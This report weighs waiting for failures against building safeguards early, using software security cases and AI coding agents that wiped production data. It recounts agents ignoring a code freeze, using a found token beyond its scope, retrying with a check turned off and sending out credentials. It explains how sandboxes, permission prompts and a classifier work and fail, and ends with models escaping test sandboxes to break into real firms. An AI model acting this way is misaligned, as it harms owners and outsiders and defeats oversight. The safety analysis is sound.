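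Fixes made after one incident can limit the damage from another years later. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an incident after which staff spent two days reinstalling machines and then several weeks adding checks to the automation that retires old ones. Three years later, a similar incident did far less damage because of those changes.

The team can count how many of its past follow-ups it finished on time, and should use that rate when deciding whether to wait. Suppose it usually finishes 60 per cent on time, and it postpones a safeguard that would prevent 80 per cent of failures until a trigger goes off. Even after the trigger goes off, the team should expect to prevent only 48 per cent of failures.

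## Software security cases

Software companies have often had to decide whether to wait for an attack before adding protections. Four cases have records long enough to show what evidence existed, how much of it decision-makers required, and the consequences of waiting. They concern the repair of known flaws, the security of package registries, public cloud storage, and programming errors that keep returning in new forms. Waiting has worked reasonably well only for the repair of known flaws.

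### Patching on evidence of exploitation

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system. Published vulnerabilities normally get a CVE number from a shared international list. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, and that the total has more than doubled since 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks searches with AI account for most of what the company is seeing. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the vulnerabilities, or about 1.4 per cent.

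Repairs cost money, because someone has to test each patch and restart the systems that need it. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 published flaws, attackers will exploit 14 of them, and each repair costs $500. Fixing everything costs $500,000, while fixing only the 14 costs $7,000. Waiting to see which flaws attackers exploit therefore saves $493,000, or about $35,000 for each exploited flaw. If a break-in would cost $2 million, waiting is cheaper as long as it adds less than about 1.8 percentage points to the chance of a break-in through each of those 14 flaws.

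The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) built a policy on this reasoning. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, CISA set up its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue in 2021 and told federal agencies to repair the listed flaws by set deadlines, but did not penalise those that were late. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives the deadlines as 14 days for recent flaws and six months for older ones. Evidence that a flaw had been exploited anywhere was therefore enough to require a repair, even if the agency itself had not been attacked. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to the catalogue in 2026 up to 27 November, 45 per cent more than its figure for 2025.

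Defenders can also act on forecasts. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). An EPSS score is a modelled probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*. FIRST compared EPSS with the older practice of repairing every flaw above a certain severity score. The comparison used 139,473 flaws, their scores on 1 October 2023 and the attacks of the next 30 days.

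| Rule | Flaws to repair | Exploited flaws covered | Repairs that attackers made necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more out of 10 | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS score of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

The forecast cut the repair work by a factor of about 21, but it missed more than a third of the flaws that attackers went on to use. A company could catch more of them by lowering the EPSS cut-off, but it would also make more unnecessary repairs. A drug regulator makes a similar trade-off when it lowers its threshold for a safety signal.

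### How soon attacks follow publication

Waiting for evidence works only if there is time to respond once it arrives. The table uses counts from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and groups flaws by the time between publication and the first known attack.

| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
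| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

Garrity (2026) calculates in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the median delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Most of the fall came from fewer attacks on very old flaws. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used within a month of publication rose only from 38 per cent to 39.

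When attackers exploit a flaw before it is published, a company that repairs every flaw immediately is as exposed as one that waits. Prompt repair often comes too late for other flaws as well. Tenable cites a Verizon report in which the median time to fully resolve a vulnerability was 43 days. A company that started every repair on publication day and took that long would still be late for about two in five exploited flaws. It would finish in time for most of the rest, and for those flaws a company that waits takes an extra risk. The size of that risk depends on how quickly attacks spread after the first one and how quickly the company can then act.

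Attacks on newly disclosed flaws can spread very fast. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that one group of attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven. CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of attacks using a publicly available exploit began within 48 hours of the exploit's release, according to Cornelißen. A 14-day deadline is too long for such cases, and many companies miss even that. Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier.

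Evidence of attacks can also be missing from the list that people watch. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against them. Only 12 were in CISA's catalogue. On 8 November several flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, received CVE numbers, and attackers began exploiting five of them within 24 hours. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that none of the program's flaws were in the catalogue on 4 December. VulnCheck maintains a competing catalogue and sells related services, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps. Still, an agency that relied on CISA's list alone would have gone nearly four weeks without a warning.

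The risk of waiting for more evidence also depends on how many flaws attackers use. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported that the number of vulnerabilities needing urgent repair had stayed flat even as the number published surged. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) likewise finds that exploitation is concentrated in a small, high-impact subset.

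VulnCheck's more recent figures are less comforting, with 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year and 1,363 by mid-November. If the two counts use the same definition, the rate rose from about 80 a month in the first half to nearly 200 a month after that. Even with the exploited share stable at 1.4 per cent, the number of attacks to respond to grows quickly because the total number of flaws does.

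Google, which counts far fewer flaws as exploited, also recorded a rise. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google's count averaged 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, rose only from 8 a month to 11. Subtracting zero-days from the totals suggests that flaws exploited after a patch existed rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, and these are the flaws where quicker patching could have stopped the attacks.

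### The new US deadlines

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced the old deadlines, which depended on exploitation alone, with a new directive. Agencies now check whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives total or partial control. The table shows some of the 16 combinations of answers.

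| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Known attacks, total control | Three days, with a search for signs of a break-in |
| No known attacks, but exposed, automatable and total control | Three days |
| Known attacks, not automatable, partial control | 14 days |
| No known attacks, not exposed, automatable, partial control | 60 days |
| No known attacks, not exposed, not automatable, partial control | Next major upgrade |

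The second row requires urgent work on a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. CISA thus acts without waiting for a failure when an attack would be severe and easy to repeat. Otherwise, it waits for evidence or for the next upgrade. This is close to the formula in which the required number of failures falls as the loss grows.

In a first analysis at one large agency, about 1 per cent of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and more than 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade. An agency can get more time by taking a system off the internet.

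The agencies must start meeting these deadlines on 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. Cybersecurity Dive points out that vendors sometimes need more than three days to produce a patch, which would force an agency to disconnect a system it needs. CISA plans to review the deadlines every year, but only to decide whether to shorten them.

### Package registries

Most software includes ready-made packages that programmers download from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Anyone who takes over a package maintainer's account can publish a malicious version, and other people's build systems may install it within minutes.

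In July 2018 an attacker logged in to npm as a maintainer of ESLint, a widely used code checker, with a password the maintainer had also used elsewhere. The attacker published a malicious release that copied npm login tokens from the machines that installed it. npm estimated that the attacker could have obtained tokens for about 4,500 accounts, and it revoked every token issued before the attack. The attacker could have used those tokens to publish more malicious packages and steal more tokens. The incident came close to being a self-spreading attack, and one did happen seven years later.

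npm already had a partial remedy. Since October 2017 it had offered two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but maintainers had to choose it. By May 2022 only 6.44 per cent of npm users had done so, according to GitHub, the code-hosting company that had bought npm two years earlier. GitHub began to require it after attackers hijacked several more popular packages in late 2021. The rule covered maintainers of the 100 most depended-on packages from February 2022, and by the end of that year those of any package with over a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents.

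npm's two-factor authentication protected logins but not the tokens that many projects used for automatic publishing, some of which never expired. It also allowed one-time codes, which people can be tricked into handing over. On 8 September 2025, a maintainer with two-factor authentication entered his login details on a fake npm site. The attacker published malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. People noticed within hours, and the attacker, who was after cryptocurrency, got very little.

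A week later researchers found a worm, later named Shai-Hulud, spreading through npm. It searched each infected machine for credentials, and when it found an npm token it published infected versions of the victim's packages. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages. On 22 September GitHub announced that it would abolish the old permanent tokens, limit the life of new ones and phase out one-time codes in favour of login methods that a fake site cannot exploit.

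A second version of the worm appeared on 24 November, and the security company Wiz found over 25,000 affected code repositories. GitHub revoked the last of the old tokens on 9 December. It is hard to say how much revoking them earlier would have helped, since the attackers also got in through badly configured build systems.

PyPI addressed the token problem in April 2023 with "trusted publishing", which lets a build service confirm that a release comes from a particular project. PyPI then issues a credential that lasts 15 minutes, so the project has no permanent token to steal. npm introduced the same method in July 2025, 27 months later and weeks before the worm.

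PyPI acted partly in response to attacks it had already suffered. In May 2022 an attacker took over a package called ctx through its maintainer's expired email domain, and in August a phishing campaign targeted maintainers. PyPI needed less evidence than npm did, and it could learn from npm's failures as well as its own.

Requiring more from volunteers has drawbacks. When PyPI told maintainers of its most popular projects in July 2022 that they would need two-factor authentication, one maintainer deleted his package and uploaded it again to escape the rule. Older versions disappeared, and other people's builds failed until PyPI restored those versions. Nobody had to rewrite much code, though, and the objections seem minor compared with the damage a worm can do.

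Short-lived credentials also don't prevent every attack. In December 2024 attackers took control of the build process of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package on PyPI, and published malicious versions through the project's trusted publishing setup, which uses short-lived credentials. They then published two more with an old permanent token, which still worked after the switch to trusted publishing because the project had never revoked it.

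### Public cloud storage

Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets. Buckets have always been private by default, but for years the settings were easy to get wrong. In June 2017 the security company UpGuard found a public bucket with details of 198 million American voters, left there by a political data firm. Within a few months it had found others belonging to contractors and partners of Verizon, the US military and several large companies.

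Amazon first relied on warnings, emailing customers whose buckets were public and adding a prominent label to its web console. In November 2018, about 17 months after the voter leak, it introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any other setting that would make a bucket public. An administrator could apply it to a whole account at once, at no charge.

Amazon's S3 Block Public Access setting was on by default for buckets created in the web console. Many companies create buckets with scripts, though, and they had to switch the setting on themselves until April 2023, when Amazon made it the default for all new buckets. In announcing the change, Amazon noted that it had long recommended the setting. The safeguard had been available for 53 months by then, but many customers' new buckets did not use it.

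The harm from the delay is hard to estimate. Leaks continued, and in April 2019 UpGuard reported that a public S3 bucket belonging to the media company Cultura Colectiva held 540 million records about Facebook users. But the 2023 default applied only to new buckets, so it would not have closed one that was already open. Nobody has counted how many leaks came from buckets that scripts created during those 53 months.

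Amazon did have a reason for caution. Some buckets are meant to be public, such as those that hold images for a website, and a sudden change would have broken scripts that created them. When Amazon announced the change in 2022, it gave customers four months to adjust. If that was enough time, it probably would have been enough in 2019 too.

The team could make the same mistake with its check on destructive commands. If engineers have to add the check to each new agent themselves, the busiest or least careful ones will probably run agents without it. The team would also think the problem was solved, so it would be less likely to notice the gap than if the check had never been built.

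### Variants of flaws that someone had already fixed

A developer who learns of an exploited flaw can fix only that flaw or also look for similar ones. Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days (previously unknown flaws), has measured how often the narrower fix fails. Of the 24 zero-days that defenders detected in 2020, six were closely related to flaws that had already been disclosed. In 2022, the figure was 17 of 41.

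Some of these variants existed because the first patch blocked one way of reaching the faulty code and left another open. Others were fixed and later reintroduced. Apple's developers fully fixed a flaw in Safari's browser engine in 2013, reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganising the code, and fixed it again in 2022 after attackers had used it. A test that replayed the original attack would probably have caught the mistake in 2016.

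Project Zero's figures depend on judgement about what counts as a variant, and they include only detected attacks. They may also exaggerate what a thorough repair could achieve, because a variant is easier to recognise once an attacker has used it. Still, the problem persisted in 2025. Microsoft patched two flaws in its SharePoint server software on 8 July, and within two weeks attackers were exploiting variants that got round the patches. *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* (2026), a CyberScoop article, lists both variants among the ten flaws that attackers targeted most that year.

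Here a broader repair in effect required a second attack. But a developer who finds one flaw can search the rest of the code for the same mistake that afternoon, without waiting for another attack. Likewise, if the team's agent destroyed the staging database because a script accepted any database name, someone can look for other scripts that do. This weakens the lean argument for such a threshold, which is that one example does not reveal the general pattern.

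### Memory safety in Android

Google went further with Android, its phone operating system, by making memory errors much harder to write. In C and C++, the languages used for most operating systems, programmers must manage memory themselves. A program may read past the end of a list, as CrowdStrike's software did, or use memory after releasing it, and attackers can often use such errors to take control of the device. The compiler for Rust, another programming language, rejects most code that could cause these errors.

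Google had plenty of evidence of memory-safety flaws in Android before it adopted Rust for the operating system. In 2019 it counted 223 such vulnerabilities, 76 per cent of Android's total. For years it had patched these flaws as they appeared, then added defences that made them harder to exploit, and later searched for them automatically. Each method helped, but programmers kept adding new flaws. In 2021 Google began to support Rust for the operating system itself, and it has since written much of its new low-level code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code unchanged.

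Android had 85 vulnerabilities caused by memory errors in 2022 and fewer than 50 in 2024. In November 2025, Google reported that memory errors had fallen below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

Rewriting tens of millions of lines would have taken many years, so it matters that Google did not have to. Most memory flaws are in new or recently changed code, because developers find and repair the older ones over time. In 2024 Google estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer of these flaws per line than new code. If the decline is exponential, the density after t years is

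d(t) = d(0) · e^(−kt),

with k between about 0.24 and 0.40 a year. Flaws in a fixed body of code would then halve every 1.7 to 2.8 years. If programmers had stopped adding memory flaws altogether in 2019, between 14 and 29 per cent would have remained in 2024. Android's count actually fell to less than 22 per cent of its 2019 level, although Google was still adding some C and C++ during those years. Its other defences must have contributed, so the agreement is only rough, but it shows how a change to new code alone can remove most of the problem within five years.

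Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, and fixed it before release. Its historical rate for C and C++ is around 1,000 per million lines. One vulnerability is a small sample, but even the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million lines. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, because attackers and researchers have had longer to study the older code.

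Rust was also less of a burden than a critic might have feared. Google reported that it had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent 25 per cent less time in code review. These gains came after engineers had learned the language and built the tools to use it in Android, and a small company might not save enough time to make up for that work. It could not have been obvious in 2019 that Rust would save more work than it required.

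Some of the delay was unavoidable. Rust had its first stable release in 2015, and for some years a company could reasonably doubt whether the language was ready for an operating system. Android is therefore a better argument for starting slow work early than for blaming Google for not finishing sooner.

### Why waiting suited patching better

The time between evidence and action varies greatly. The table's figure for patching is the deadline after a flaw enters the catalogue, and many organisations miss it.

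| Safeguard | Clear evidence | Required or on by default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of a catalogued flaw | First confirmed attack | Usually 3 to 14 days after listing | Days |
| Two-factor login for the top 100 npm packages | July 2018 | February 2022 | 43 months |
| End of npm's old permanent tokens | July 2018 | December 2025 | 89 months |
| Blocked public access for all new S3 buckets | June 2017 | April 2023 | 70 months |
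| Memory-safe language for new Android system code | 2019 or earlier | Supported from 2021 | At least 2 years |

Part of the explanation is how much a single decision covers. Each patch repairs one flaw, and attackers never use the great majority of flaws, so patching all of them early wastes most of the effort. A default that blocks public access covers every future bucket, so Amazon did not need to predict which customer would make a mistake, just as GitHub did not need to know whose token a worm would steal. Beck's objection that programmers guess wrongly about future needs is much weaker against this kind of safeguard.

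Patching also lets most organisations learn from the first victim's loss, because thousands of others can fix the same flaw before anyone attacks them. As in the models of reactive defence, this fails when the response is slow or nobody notices the first attack.

GitHub and Amazon also had evidence from other people's losses, but much of the harm from waiting fell on those same people. When a worm spreads, a package registry loses some reputation, while its users lose passwords and money. A storage provider can correctly point out that the customer chose the setting. A company has less reason to count failures when other people bear the losses, though the record does not prove that this is why GitHub and Amazon waited, and both had users who would have complained about an earlier change.

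These cases are clearer in hindsight, since nobody keeps a list of defaults that annoyed users for years without preventing anything. Two-factor authentication and private buckets required so little effort that they might have been worthwhile even without the worm and the leaks, but that isn't true of every precaution someone could have proposed in 2018.

Android's success with new code also depends on flaws in old code becoming rarer as developers find and repair them. The registries and Amazon could not rely on this. An old public bucket stays public until someone closes it, and the forgotten Ultralytics token still worked after the project had adopted something better. An agent's credentials are more like that token. If the team issues narrow credentials only to new agents, the broad ones it issued last year will be just as dangerous next year, so it needs to find and revoke them.

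## Coding agents that destroyed production data

The team in the running example fears that its agent will destroy live data as well as a staging copy. Owners and journalists have described at least six cases between July 2025 and October 2026 in which other people's agents wiped a live system or its data. Five of them happened after the first was public. Whether those later teams should have acted sooner depends on whose failures they should have counted as evidence.

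### Four cases in nine months

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform that builds and hosts software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. It deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin writes on SaaStr that he had warned it eleven times in capital letters. He thought the biggest problem was that development and production shared one database, which he had not realised.

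The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised separate development and production databases and a refund, NDTV reported. The separation was in beta within about a week, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's users had been asking how to separate the two databases since at least January.

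In mid-December 2025, Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that AWS customers use to track their costs. Reuters cites a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but the engineer using it had broader permissions, according to Gizmodo.

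Amazon blames a misconfigured role, not AI, and says any tool or person could have caused the same trouble. It has since required peer review for access to production. The dispute matters little to a team choosing a safeguard, because narrower permissions would have helped whether the role or the AI was at fault.

News of the Kiro outage broke on 20 February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how, six days later, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) lost the live system behind his online data courses. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put them in one setup to save $5 to $10 a month.

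Grigorev had left Terraform's state file, which lists the resources it manages, on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again. He stopped it and asked Claude to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and didn't notice when Claude unpacked it. Terraform's list now included the real course platform. Claude then ran the command that deletes everything on the list, which destroyed the database, two and a half years of student work and the automatic backups.

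AWS support found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. While he waited, he moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection and set up backups outside Terraform's control.

On Friday 24 April, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor. It was working in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It found a token, a credential for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, his hosting provider. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. The volume also held its own backups, and the newest copy he could restore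 was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

Railway had recovered the data by Monday, Tom's Hardware reported. Abdelwahab gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Before the accident, Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API, which programs use, deleted volumes at once. Within days, Railway gave the API the same delay.

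Two later cases ended worse. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. In October an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show. The backup also failed, and months of work were lost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

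### Whose failures count

Suppose each of these teams had a rule to add safeguards after the second failure. For each of the six cases, the table shows how many of the others were already public when it happened.

| Case | Already public | Data recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | 1 | No data loss reported |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | 2 | Yes, after 24 hours |
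| PocketOS, April 2026 | 3 | Yes, within three days |
| Test database mix-up, July 2026 | 4 | In part |
| Television season, October 2026 | 5 | No |

A rule that requires repeated failures before building a safety tool cannot prevent a team's first loss if the team counts only its own failures. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane mention no earlier deletion of this kind by their own agents, so under this rule each would have had no safeguard when the loss happened and would have built one only after another loss.

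How many failures a company counts depends on what it accepts as one. Amazon acknowledges the Kiro outage. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* also reports a second incident, which Amazon said had no effect on a "customer facing AWS service". Under a rule that requires action after two failures, Amazon would have to act only if it counted the second incident. Model suppliers can see more failures than their customers can. Anthropic's Claude models were running in three of the six cases, and Anthropic also keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One entry is an attempt to run migrations, which change a database's structure, against a production database.

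The industry's second case became public six days before Grigorev's loss. That was enough time to add the safeguards he later put in place in a day, but not to build a check that takes eight weeks. He published his account in early March, about seven weeks before the PocketOS deletion, so a team that read it then and started an eight-week project would have finished about a week after the deletion.

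A serious weakness of an industry count is that nobody knows how many agent runs put data at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents complete 100 million runs a year with access to live data, and that owners report five that destroyed it. If those were the only losses, a team with 52,000 runs a year would expect one in 385 years. At $2 million a loss, its expected loss would be $5,200 a year, far too little to justify a $100,000 safety check. But the public record would look the same if owners reported only one deletion in a hundred, in which case the expected loss would be $520,000 a year and the check would pay for itself in under three months.

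The published cases are much better evidence of how agents destroy live systems than of how often they do. A team should therefore count another team's failure as its own when both share the conditions that made the failure possible. Crane's loss is relevant to any team whose agent could reach a credential that deletes production data and whose backups would disappear too, even if that team uses a different editor and host. If the agent has no route to production, more such cases would not be a reason to add the check. Many teams presumably give their agents the same access as Crane did and lose nothing, so these conditions don't predict an accident, but they do mean that one bad command is enough to cause one.

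Some suppliers have acted on the number of incidents across the industry. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma, which makes a database toolkit, dropped the database reset command in version 8 because agents kept wiping production databases. The change came a year after the Replit case, but it protects every customer who upgrades.

### The missing safeguards

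Lemkin's code freeze and the rules in Crane's project were instructions to a model, and both agents broke them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes measures that influence what a model tends to do from limits on what it can do. The four safeguards missing from these cases are all limits on what a model can do.

The simplest safeguard is to separate test and production systems, so that an agent working on one has no connection to the other. Replit's agent now reads production data through a read-only copy. Grigorev's agent had recommended separate setups, which would have cost him at most $120 a year. If a day's outage cost him only $5,000, preventing one every 40 years would have justified the expense, so he didn't need a count of failures to decide.

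Separation fails when a credential works on both sides, as Crane's did. Narrowly scoped credentials allow only the operations and systems a task requires. Crane complains that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, and that customers had asked for scoped tokens for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but admits that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. These accounts are partly compatible, because a project token limits where it can be used, and Crane also wanted to limit what it could do. Customers were still asking for scoped keys after the deletion, in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum.

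Giving an agent a narrow credential does little good if it can find a broader one in another file. Anthropic's log includes an agent that hit a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens, much as Crane's agent did. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt that asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the attack, because the request came from the user and looked legitimate.

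Backups need the same protection. Crane's were on the volume that the agent deleted, and Grigorev's disappeared with the database. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it, which tests the backup and gives him a spare database. The program then shuts this database down, so he pays only for its storage.

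The fourth safeguard is confirmation of destructive commands. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway chose to delay deletions instead, which interrupts nobody but helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. Each measure has to cover every route into production. Amazon required two approvals for Kiro's changes, but an engineer's broader permissions were enough to bypass them.

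### Approval fatigue

At first, Claude Code's main safeguard was user confirmation. It could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests stop reading them. Users approved about 93 per cent of requests by one count, and 97 per cent by a later one.

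Suppose a developer gets 100 approval requests a day, and one in 2,000 is dangerous. Reading each for 30 seconds would take her 50 minutes a day, and she would find something dangerous about once in 20 working days. She would approve almost all the requests whether or not she read them carefully, so she has little reason to keep doing it.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because they read plans more closely than commands or because plans are wrong more often. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence of carelessness, because paid testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. Many users also turn off some or all of the permission checks. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some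 shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox the company introduced in October 2025 that makes most permission requests unnecessary. The operating system stops the agent from changing files outside its working folder, and a proxy, a program that all its traffic must pass through, lets it contact only approved servers. The agent needs both limits, because an agent hijacked by an attacker could send out any secret it can read if its network access were unrestricted, or tamper with the system to gain that access if it could change any file.

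The agent rarely has to ask inside the sandbox, and requests fell by 84 per cent. The developer in the example would have 16 requests to read, which would take eight minutes.

In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one. Limiting an agent's changes to one folder is meant to prevent this, but Anthropic built its 2025 sandbox on features of macOS and Linux rather than Windows.

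Approving a server can also allow more than the owner intended. Outsiders reported a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, in which hidden instructions made the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The agent could do this because Anthropic's servers were on the approved list. Similarly, a developer who approved Railway's server so that an agent could publish a website would also have given the agent access to Railway's delete command.

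### The incident log and the classifier

In 2026, Anthropic added auto mode for actions that a sandbox can't contain. In this mode, a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most subscription plans since August. Anthropic based its design partly on an internal incident log. In one entry, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent deleted the shared copies on the server. In another, a check blocked a software release, and the agent retried with the check turned off. Anthropic wrote more than twenty default rules covering such behaviour, and tested the classifier on 52 real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged later.

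This is close to the lean advice to collect several examples before building something general. But Anthropic collected its examples across a whole company, and some were actions an employee stopped in time. A small team would need years to gather as many.

The classifier still missed about one in six of these actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Consent can be hard to judge. Grigorev, for example, had asked the agent to delete duplicates, which could easily look like permission for the command that deleted everything.

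Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The classifier may not account for the whole difference, because a model graded the sessions and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Still, the classifier has stopped at least one potentially expensive accident inside the company, when Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.

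### What the teams gained by waiting

A lean programmer could defend much of this record. The lead time for safeguards was short, since Grigorev added his within a day, Railway within days and Replit within about a week. In the first four cases, the owners recovered whatever they had lost. Limits on agents can also slow work. Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan and runs every command himself, so he gives up much of the speed he wanted from an agent. Business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes than those who don't, though the keenest users may have adopted it first.

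Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and the company thinks it makes its developers more productive. A team that had kept its agents away from everything important since the Replit case would have missed some of that benefit.

But the owners did not know beforehand that they could recover their data. Grigorev depended on a copy that he could not see, and Crane spent a weekend rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails before Railway found a copy of his data. The later losses in July and October were partly or wholly permanent. A short lead time is also a weak reason to put off a safeguard that costs almost nothing. If an engineer can narrow the agent's credentials in a day, for $800, the work pays for itself by removing a one-in-2,500 chance of losing a $2 million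 database.

Waiting made more sense for the expensive check on commands. A team that postponed its $100,000 project after the Replit case could have used Anthropic's classifier a year later at no extra charge on most subscription plans. The team would have saved most of the money, provided its agent could not delete production data in the meantime.

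## AI test environments that were not sealed

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems to learn which protections the models need before release. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent must break into an invented company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The sandbox is then the main protection for everyone outside the test. In 2026, agents in such tests broke into real organisations' systems. The published accounts record which safeguards existed at the time, which were missing, and how long the missing ones took to build.

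### The disclosures of July to September

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox during an internal test and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and the models found previously unknown flaws in that service. OpenAI later established that the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

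Anthropic began searching its own records two days after the disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. All six runs took place in test environments supplied by Irregular, a security company that helps AI developers run such tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

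In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

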